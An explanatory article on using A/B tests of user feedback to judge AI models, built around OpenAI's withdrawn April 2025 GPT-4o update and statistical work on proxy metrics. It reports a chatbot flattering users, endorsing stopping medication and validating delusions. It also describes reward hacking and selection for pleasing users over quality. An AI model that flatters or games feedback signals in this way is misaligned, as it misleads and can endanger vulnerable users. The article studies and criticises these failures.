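# A/B tests on user feedback as a measure of AI product performance

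## How an A/B test on user feedback works

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares what they do. Each group and the version it receives make up an arm of the test. Users in the control arm keep the current version, and users in the test arm get the new one. The method is the same as in randomised trials in medicine and agriculture, but applied online. Firms such as Google, Microsoft and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu that draws on their work at large technology companies.

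Companies that build AI products use the same method to choose between models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a ChatGPT update to a small number of users before releasing it widely, and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

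A feedback metric is a number that a company computes from users' reactions or behaviour. Performance is how well the product serves the user's purpose, through correct answers, finished tasks, sound decisions and lasting benefit. Engagement is how much and how often people use the product, whether or not it serves them. A feedback metric might track performance, engagement, or how much people like what they read. Which one it tracks matters more once a company selects or trains models to raise the metric.

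### Why companies test on live users

An offline evaluation, which tests models on a fixed set of prompts without live users, is a cheaper way to compare two models. Anthropic's engineering team recommends offline tests as the first check in its guide to evaluating AI agents, because developers can repeat them on every change without exposing users to a bad version. It also warns that these tests create false confidence when the prompts differ from what people ask for in practice. It gives the example of Qodo, a code-review start-up that at first saw little improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the gains were in longer tasks.

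Live tests also catch damage that offline evaluations miss. Teams at the music service Spotify roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch to keep secondary measures such as session length, crash rates and retention (the share of users who come back within a stated period) from getting worse. No offline evaluation had flagged those problems, according to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*. Developers are also poor judges of their own ideas. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than half of the ideas companies test generally bring no meaningful improvement.

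An update can also pass every offline benchmark and then show no gain in a live test. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) calls this the "eval-engagement gap". The benchmarks may have been wrong, or the model may have improved in a way the engagement metric didn't detect. A company can't tell which happened from the gap alone.

### One test, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a new chatbot model and wants to know whether to replace the current one. It first picks the metric it will use to decide, such as the share of users who return within seven days. Software then runs each user's account number through a hash function, which turns it into an effectively random number that determines whether the user gets the current model or the new one. The same account always produces the same number, so a user gets the same model on every visit.

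The company then waits while people chat as usual. A test typically lasts three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026), a paper from a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Measuring engagement takes seven days for the Meta assistant studied in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026).

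At the end, 40.0% of the 200,000 users in the control arm have returned, compared with 40.6% of the 200,000 in the test arm. Companies often report this difference of 0.6 percentage points as lift, the percentage change relative to the control arm, which here is 0.6/40.0, or 1.5%.

Some difference would turn up even between two identical models, because chance puts slightly keener users in one arm. The standard error measures how large such accidents tend to be. For two proportions p₁ and p₀ in arms of n₁ and n₀ users it is

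SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

which comes to about 0.155 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from 0.3 to 0.9 points. If the company repeated the whole test many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true difference. This one excludes zero, so by the usual convention the result is statistically significant. With only 20,000 users in each arm the same percentages would give an interval from −0.4 to +1.6, and the company could not say whether the new model had helped or hurt.

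Small effects therefore need very large tests. Larsen and colleagues give a rule of thumb that each arm needs 16σ²/δ² users, where σ is the metric's standard deviation and δ is the smallest effect the test should have an 80% chance of detecting. For the chatbot, that is about 107,000 users per arm. Halving δ quadruples the number of users needed. In one of their examples, a giant online retailer would need 18.4 billion users to detect a 0.02% change in revenue within a week.

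When deciding whether to release the new model, the company first looks at the interval. An interval entirely above zero favors the new model, and one entirely below zero counts against it. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't settled which model is better, though the true effect may not be zero. The company also checks guardrail metrics, commonly response time and crash rate, which must not worsen regardless of the result on the main metric. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that estimated effects are one of several inputs to a launch decision.

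### A live test at Google Labs

*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports an A/B test of a Google Labs tool that turns a written request into a designed app screen. The new version added a planning step in which the model proposed several visual styles and the software picked one at random before the model wrote any code. Google hashed users into 1,000 buckets. After a short, smaller trial, it gave 100 buckets the old version and 100 the new one. The test ran for 54 days and covered 3.39 million tasks.

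Users of the old version gave 0.197 thumbs-down votes per 1,000 screens and users of the new version gave 0.168, a fall of 14.6%. The confidence interval runs from −32.8% to +3.5%, so the fall is not statistically significant. The test covered millions of tasks but collected only 430 thumbs-down votes in one arm and 366 in the other. Treating every vote as independent would give a narrower interval, roughly −26% to −2%, and a statistically significant result. Google's platform instead estimates the error from the variation between buckets of users. The wider interval this produces suggests that the votes were not independent, perhaps because some people vote repeatedly.

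Thumbs ratings favoured the new version, but the other metrics did not. The share of conversations in which users asked the tool to fix its work stayed flat, at about 38% in both arms, and exports of finished designs did not improve. With the new version, the number of active users, summed over days, was 1.3% lower, server errors rose from 0.762% to 0.799%, and fewer tasks finished within 100 seconds. The intervals for these three differences excluded zero. But Google reported 17 metrics without adjusting for their number, and even if the new version had no effect on any of them, about one interval would be expected to exclude zero by chance. A team's decision to release could therefore depend on whether it looked at thumbs or active users.

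### What users' signals record

Explicit votes, such as the thumbs under a chatbot's answer, are the most familiar feedback signal but also one of the rarest. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) puts the share of users who give them at 1–3%. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), a study of the Asta research assistants, readers voted on fewer than 2% of reports. Voters are self-selected, so they may differ from users who don't vote. The meaning of a vote also depends on what the user can check. A programmer who has run the code knows whether it works, while someone reading an answer about an unfamiliar illness can mostly judge how convincing it sounds.

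A side-by-side choice is less vague than a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down because the user compares two answers to the same prompt. Google occasionally shows users of its AI Studio two responses and asks which they prefer, and ChatGPT does much the same. One person sees both versions, so the comparison is not between separate groups of users. However, users normally choose before acting on either answer, and some refuse to choose. One user reports in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that they delete the chat whenever the request appears.

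Written complaints carry more detail. Some reach the company as bug reports, but users make many of them in the conversation itself, for example by telling the chatbot that it misread the question. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, collected such remarks from two large sets of chat logs and tried to use their content to improve a model. The model did better on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Even a complaint that shows what went wrong in one exchange can be a noisy guide to improving the model.

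The other measures track behaviour, so they require no effort from users and cover all of them. *SkillChain* (2026), a study of a shopping assistant, measures how many users click a product or ask a follow-up question, in how many sessions they scroll to the end of the answer, how many seconds they spend on the page and what share of them return. These measures are hard to interpret. People ask a second question because the first answer interested them or because it failed. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that long sessions with a coding assistant "could reflect delight or frustration". Zhang and colleagues declined to count single-visit projects as good or bad, because the user may have got the design at once or given up.

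Return visits are the behavioural signal that companies defend most readily. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success but says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. The Asta data give this modest support, with a return rate of 62.3% for reports that a language model had graded as high quality and 54.7% for those it had graded as low. However, report quality was not randomly assigned, and more than half of the readers of low-graded reports still came back.

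Accepted or kept output is probably the most direct measure of performance. A user who exports a design or keeps suggested code has used the product's work, even if an error surfaces later. Specific complaints are almost as direct. Votes and side-by-side choices record the user's opinion of an answer, so they reflect performance only as far as the user can judge it. Return visits, continued conversation and time on the page are closest to measuring engagement.

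### Two meanings of "valid"

Calling an A/B test valid can mean that the new version caused the change in the metric (internal validity) or that the metric measures performance (construct validity). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two.

Randomisation gives an A/B test internal validity. Kohavi and colleagues describe how Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more of them and also cancel less. Random assignment spreads heavy users evenly across the arms, so they cannot cause a difference between them. It also protects against other changes that happen during the test. Midway through the Google Labs test, the company switched to a newer underlying model, and server errors in the control arm fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. If Google had released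 its planning step to everyone that week and compared errors before and after, the planning step would have appeared to cause that drop. Randomisation protects less well if users in one arm influence those in the other, or if something besides the tested change reaches only one arm.

Construct validity is a separate matter, and a larger sample does not improve it. A feedback metric is a proxy, which a company measures in place of the outcome that matters because it is easier or faster to observe. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states that substituting a proxy should preserve the causal question. If τ(y) is the effect of the new version on the outcome of interest y, and τ(y′) is its effect on the proxy y′, then the substitution requires τ(y′) = τ(y). For example, a chatbot update might make answers warmer without changing their accuracy, and the experiment might correctly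 measure a 0.6-point rise in returns. With ten times as many users, the company would know the size of that rise more precisely but would still know nothing about accuracy.

Platforms care about outcomes over quarters and years, but ordinary tests are too short to observe them, so platforms extrapolate from the first days or weeks. A seven-day return rate, for example, is used as a proxy for long-term use, which is itself a proxy for benefit to the user. Effects often change in size after the first few days, when the novelty has worn off, though the experts in Sigerson and colleagues disagreed about how often that would change a decision.

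### From testing on feedback to training on it

Companies can also use these signals to train the model. A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. To improve it further, they need a way to score answers that nobody has written in advance. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI took messages from conversations, sampled several replies and had human trainers rank them from best to worst. It used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgement as a score.

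Reinforcement learning uses that score to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes responses to a prompt, the reward model or some other signal rates them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight on each affects the chatbot's behaviour. Because training favours whatever raises the score, a model can learn to score highly in ways that don't serve the score's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

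Choosing between models with A/B tests creates a weaker form of the same pressure. A company that tests twenty candidate models and keeps the one with the best return rate has optimised for return visits, even if it never used data on return visits in training. If users' votes were also used as the training reward, a test that counts those votes is no longer an independent check, because a model that has learned to win thumbs-up votes will tend to do well in it.

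## The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B test

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after an A/B test in which users seemed to like it. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic. According to its post-mortem, OpenAI had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes both to train the new version and to test it. Later press reports give a different account of why the company released the update.

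### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it beforehand. Staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation. A hacker who claimed to have extracted the earlier prompt wrote in a post that it included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone (Fortune, 2025). On Monday 28 April OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow.

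Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user claimed to have stopped their medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

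These answers also broke OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. It says that the assistant exists to help users, not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. By that standard, the update performed worse than OpenAI intended, whatever users thought of it.

### The checks before release

OpenAI usually develops and tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them into a single update. The combined model goes through another round of checks, which OpenAI's post-mortem describes.

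Offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also do what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", talking to the model to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. Safety evaluations can block a release, but they concentrate on harm that a malicious user might cause, and also cover answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. Models that might be capable of severe harm undergo further tests, including red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

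A model that passes the safety checks and looks like an improvement then goes into a small A/B test, which measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The April update did well in most of these checks. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the model. OpenAI did not publish how many users were in each arm, how long the test ran or how much any metric changed, so outsiders can't tell which of the three signals improved or whether any difference was larger than chance would produce.

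Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the release checks measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

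### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

OpenAI trained the April update with an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. The company believes this signal and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can either criticise it or praise it. The primary signal scores the criticism 0.8 and the praise 0.5. The thumbs signal, which predicts how users will vote, scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the criticism scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the praise scores 0.58, so training favours criticism. With equal weights, the criticism scores 0.60 and the praise 0.70, so training favours praise. Training switches to favouring praise once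 the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published its weights.

Thumbs votes had some value as a training signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI said in its post-mortem. But users can also vote for an answer because it agrees with them. Georgetown Law cites 2023 research by Anthropic in which models trained to predict human preferences often scored well-written flattery above a correct answer.

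This explanation is only OpenAI's early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To separate the causes, OpenAI could have trained the same update without the thumbs signal and compared the two models. It has not published such a comparison.

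The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The instruction to match the user's vibe could be what he meant, but the blogger Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed removing it as part of the fix. The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI changed it on the Sunday and still replaced the model on the Monday. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety testing of a later model, also states that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

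It's also unclear how new the use of feedback in training was. The post-mortem calls the thumbs signal an addition. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs votes as a normal part of how the company trains its models, and blames the update's problems on too much attention to short-term feedback.

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli, suggests that the practice went back further. It reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between paired answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But because the model did well with users, engineers kept using these signals for later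 updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

If the report is right, people's preference for GPT-4o had diverged from some offline measures of its ability before April. The users weren't necessarily wrong, because an answer can be clearer or better suited to its reader without showing more scientific knowledge. But their preference was not good evidence that the model had become more capable.

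### Why the A/B test missed the problem

OpenAI used user feedback both to train this update and to test it before release, so the test could not catch any mistake that users made both times.

Suppose one conversation in ten is about a bad plan that the user is fond of. In these conversations, 40% of votes are thumbs-up when the chatbot criticises the plan and 70% when it praises it. In all other conversations, 60% of votes are thumbs-up, and users are equally likely to vote in every conversation. If the old model always criticises bad plans, its thumbs-up rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 60%, or 58%. A new model that always praises them gets 61%, a relative lift of about 5%, all of it from the conversations in which it served users worse.

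The new model could even be slightly worse at everything else and still win the A/B test. If its thumbs-up rate in the other conversations fell from 60% to 58%, its overall rate would be 59.2%, which is higher than the old model's.

Side-by-side preferences offered little extra protection. A user who likes hearing that their plan is brilliant will probably choose the flattering answer over the critical one. If OpenAI was still training on paired choices, as the Wall Street Journal reported, then it had also trained the model on two of the three signals in the A/B test.

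Patterns of use were potentially a more independent measure. People might tire of flattery after a few days and come back less often. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so a longer test might have produced a different result. But flattery might also bring people back, and then usage, like the votes, would favour a flattering model.

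After the full release, staff recognised the problem within about two days, partly from user feedback. This may be because people were now judging the chatbot differently. A thumbs vote is usually one person's reaction to an answer to their own question. Someone who reads a stranger's conversation online, or who invents an absurd business plan to see what the chatbot will say, has less reason to enjoy the praise. The pattern is also easier to notice across many such examples than in a single chat. OpenAI has not said which feedback persuaded it to act, so this explanation is a guess.

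The company had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against users' preference for the new version. None of this implies that the random assignment was faulty.

### The New York Times investigation

A November 2025 New York Times investigation puts more emphasis on engagement. According to The Decoder's summary of it, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, a version of the April update called "HH" became the favourite because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which handled the chatbot's tone, found HH too sycophantic in a vibe check and warned against releasing it, but management approved it.

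OpenAI and the Times agree that the A/B test favoured the update, that some staff had reservations and that the company gave the test result more weight. They differ on what the result was. OpenAI wrote broadly about users liking the model and did not rank its three signals, while the Times singled out return visits. Both could be right, since return visits are one pattern of use. But if OpenAI based its decision on return visits, it chose the update for engagement more than for users' opinions of its answers. And if it picked HH from several candidates on that basis, the test selected for whatever brought people back.

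The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the warning before the launch. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers had found the model slightly off. The Times reported that the responsible team identified sycophancy by name and advised against release. OpenAI may have meant only that sycophancy was not on the list of things testers had to check, but "slightly off" would still be a mild description of a team's objection to a launch.

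OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, because overruling a vague impression looks less careless than overruling a specific objection. But if the Times relied on people's memories, those people may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was. Internal messages from April could settle this. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's list of open questions included what those messages contained and who approved the release.

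OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but The Decoder reports that this version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy. That month, Altman had begun receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't simply be attributed to the withdrawn update, since it was live for only a few days and the emails began before it.

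The A/B test compared the update with the model already in use, so it could only show which model users preferred. If both were sycophantic, the test would have needed an absolute limit on sycophancy as well as a comparison between the two models, even if it had measured sycophancy accurately.

This case shows that a model can pass an A/B test on user feedback and still be bad enough for its maker to withdraw it within days, but one case can't show how often this happens. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year by May 2025. The one withdrawal doesn't imply a failure rate of one in five, because milder problems in the other updates might have gone unnoticed and OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the harmful updates that its A/B tests caught. People heard about this update because its flattery was so obvious. A model that agreed with users more subtly might have passed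 the same test and stayed in use.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first promise was to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it collects and uses feedback. It also said it would train its models away from sycophancy, let more users try updates before release and offer a choice of default personalities. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help if people come to regret advice they once liked. But it still measures opinion, and a user who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied.

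In a post-mortem three days after the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from staff impressions and the A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, an early "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. It also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.

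In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback, without explaining the change, and that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It said it aimed to help people do what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it continued to track return visits, the metric that had favoured HH, according to the Times.

The GPT-5 system card, from the same month, contains the most concrete evidence of a change. OpenAI took conversations similar to real ChatGPT traffic, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, and a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers scored 0.040.

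OpenAI then measured sycophancy in live A/B tests. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new chat model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The offline score had fallen by a similar proportion, 64%. This was a much better use of an A/B test than the one in April, because OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in real users' conversations instead of relying on users to object to it.

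The card gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals or baseline rate of sycophancy for the live test. OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train GPT-5 and to evaluate it. If the same grading method produced both sets of scores, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The section on sycophancy sets no score above which OpenAI would refuse to release a model, so outsiders can't check whether the company keeps its promise to block releases over sycophancy.

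Outside evaluators also found less sycophancy in GPT-5. In a comparison by Surge AI, which supplies human ratings of AI models, evaluators flagged some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. One of them preferred GPT-4o, though, because it felt like talking to a friend.

OpenAI later extended its tests to emotional reliance, a related problem. Its research on this was not yet part of the release process at the time of the April update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a model update on 3 October, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI compared the updated model with the August version using new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance.

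According to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), the changes that made ChatGPT less sycophantic also lowered engagement, and OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise it again without bringing the sycophancy back. In an October memo, Turley set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Platformer gives no figure for the drop in engagement, but if the report is correct, an A/B test judged on return visits could have rejected the less sycophantic model, just as one had favoured the more sycophantic model in April.

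Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* describes a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told staff in December 2025 to make "better use of user signals". Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. But the phrase could also mean correcting for the signals' bias towards agreeable answers.

OpenAI also considered users who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let people choose the newer models' style and tone, Fortune (2026) reported. By February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them objected to the extra safeguards in GPT-5.2, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. Their complaints showed what they wanted, but acting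 on them fully would have meant removing protections that OpenAI had added for users' benefit.

The dispute over that balance has since reached the courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging and that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions. It also reports that OpenAI pointed to its safeguards, including parental controls and break reminders.

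## When a feedback metric can stand in for performance

A feedback metric stands in for performance in the way a surrogate endpoint stands in for a health outcome in a medical trial. A trial of a heart drug should ideally count deaths, but deaths are rare and take years to accumulate, so researchers often use a surrogate they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure. Much of what statisticians have worked out about medical surrogates also applies to feedback metrics.

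### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the condition that later work on surrogates starts from. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

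P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. When both requirements hold, a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged cannot change the outcome, so researchers can test for an effect on the surrogate instead.

Tumour shrinkage, for example, fails the condition as a surrogate for survival in cancer trials if one of the drugs is toxic enough to kill patients, because the toxicity affects survival independently of its effect on the tumour. Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may serve for comparing two blood-pressure drugs but probably not two cholesterol drugs. By the same reasoning, the validity of thumbs votes depends on the change being tested. They may be a good guide when an update fixes a bug that garbled answers, but a bad one when it makes the chatbot's tone warmer.

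The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress them seemed likely to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors first gave patients the drugs, then randomised only the 1,727 whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average follow-up of 10 months, compared with 3.0% of the 725 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they had improved the surrogate in every randomised patient.

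A treatment can improve a surrogate, or proxy, that is positively correlated with an outcome and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It means that correlation with the outcome among patients or users, however strong, isn't enough to justify a proxy.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a review of cancer trials, lists disease-free survival as a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon cancer, and metastasis-free survival as a good one in localised prostate cancer. Tumour response failed as a surrogate in most advanced solid tumours. Researchers learned which surrogates worked by comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on survival, and they could not have told from plausibility alone.

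### A worse chatbot can win more votes

OpenAI's April update may have won its A/B test because users voted for answers that served them badly. The worse version can also come out ahead in a vote count even when users in both arms like correct answers more than wrong ones.

Suppose a company tests a more flattering version of its chatbot, and each arm produces 1,000 answers. The numbers are invented.

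| | Control version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 650 |
| Thumbs-up rate for correct answers | 4% | 5% |
| Thumbs-up rate for wrong answers | 2% | 3.5% |
| Overall thumbs-up rate | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The flattering version makes 50 more mistakes and gets about 32% more thumbs-up votes. Users still upvote correct answers more often than wrong ones, but flattery makes them more likely to upvote any answer, especially a wrong one.

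A formula separates the two effects. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the thumbs-up rate for correct answers and b the rate for wrong ones, with 0 marking the control arm and 1 the test arm. The change in the overall rate is

(a₀ − b₀)(p₁ − p₀) + [(a₁ − a₀)p₁ + (b₁ − b₀)(1 − p₁)]

The term before the square brackets is the effect of the lost accuracy if users had kept voting as they did in the control arm. It comes to 0.02 × (−0.05), or −0.1 percentage points. The term in brackets is the effect of users' greater generosity, 0.01 × 0.65 + 0.015 × 0.35, or +1.175 points. The sum is +1.075 points. The less accurate version would still have won if users' greater generosity had added just over 0.1 points.

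Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derived an equivalent formula for language models that grade other models' answers. If the grader does better than guessing and is equally accurate in both arms, its errors shrink the measured difference but don't reverse it. If its accuracy differs between the arms, an improvement can look like a loss, or the reverse. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a grader that is three points worse at recognising good answers in the test arm turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25. Users who vote on answers are also graders, and flattery changes how they grade.

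Collecting more votes would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. By the rule of thumb from Larsen and colleagues, it would need about 4,500 answers per arm to detect the rise in votes, if votes were independent. It could detect the fall in accuracy by having experts grade about 1,350 answers per arm. Grading an answer costs far more than counting a vote, but it would measure accuracy, which is what the company needs to know.

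Prentice's condition fails in this example because a thumbs-up is weaker evidence of a correct answer in the test arm than in the control arm. Of the answers that got a thumbs-up, 82% were correct in the control arm and 73% in the test arm. The condition would fail even without the flattery. If users had voted at the control arm's rates in both arms, the thumbs-up rate would have been 3.4% in the control arm and 3.3% in the test arm, so the A/B test would have picked the more accurate version. But only 79% of the test arm's liked answers would have been correct, still below the control arm's 82%.

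A user's vote is a result of answer quality, whereas a medical surrogate usually lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome. The vote therefore doesn't have to carry the update's whole effect. Thumbs votes will move in the same direction as performance if correct answers attract more positive votes and the update doesn't change how users react to an answer of a given quality. A change of tone will almost certainly violate the second condition, because its purpose is to change how users react.

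### From one update to the next

To rely on votes in its next test without grading the answers, a company needs to know more than whether votes tracked accuracy in the last one. It needs what Schultzberg, using a term from medical statistics, calls trial-level surrogacy. This means that across a class of comparable changes, those that improve the proxy (votes) more also tend to improve the outcome (accuracy) more.

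This is a different property from Prentice's, and Schultzberg proves that either can hold without the other. Suppose two updates each affect learning only by lengthening conversations, but the longer conversations help users learn more after the first update and leave them more confused after the second. Conversation length could then satisfy Prentice's condition in both tests, but the company could not tell from a rise in length whether its next update had helped. Schultzberg's paper is about offline scores as a proxy for results with live users, but the argument does not depend on the choice of proxy or outcome.

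How closely votes and accuracy appear to be related also depends on which changes a company treats as comparable. Its bug fixes might improve both, while its changes of tone improve neither. If it plots all the changes together, votes and accuracy will appear closely related, even if gains in votes don't predict gains in accuracy within either group. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is zero within each of two such groups and 0.81 when the groups are pooled.

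Companies can use their past tests to estimate how well a proxy has predicted an outcome. Netflix did this with 200 tests, according to *PROXIMA* (2026). But the estimate may not hold for a new kind of change. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) shows that a language model's predictions can replace human responses in experiments if two conditions hold. These are Prentice's condition and comparability, which means that the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays the same in the new experiment. A company can check both conditions on old treatments but cannot confirm them for a treatment it has never tried.

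They illustrate this with a simulation in which a surrogate passes when tested on two old treatments, then misses part of the effect of a new one. The simulation is weak support because the errors were similar in size, at 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30 for the old comparison and 0.14 on a true effect of 0.72 for the new one. But the argument holds without it. If a company has never released an update that made its chatbot flatter people, its records can't show how flattery affects what a vote means.

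### Picking the highest scorer

So far the company has compared one new version with one old one. Choosing the best of many new versions creates a further problem, even if none of them changes how users react to quality.

Suppose each candidate's score S is the sum of its quality, Q, and a part P that pleases users without serving them. Q and P vary independently from candidate to candidate, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero. A candidate with score S then has an expected quality of

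E[Q | S] = S × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(P))

where the variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts Q from S. That slope is the covariance of Q and S, which equals var(Q) because P is independent of Q, divided by the variance of S.

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the pleasing part has one of 2, quality makes up 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of the winner's lead. The best of 20 candidates would score about 4.2 units above average, with about 0.8 from quality and 3.3 from pleasing. If the company had graded quality directly, the best of 20 would have been 1.9 units better than average. With 1,000 candidates, the top score rises to 7.2 units above average, but the winner's quality rises only to 1.4.

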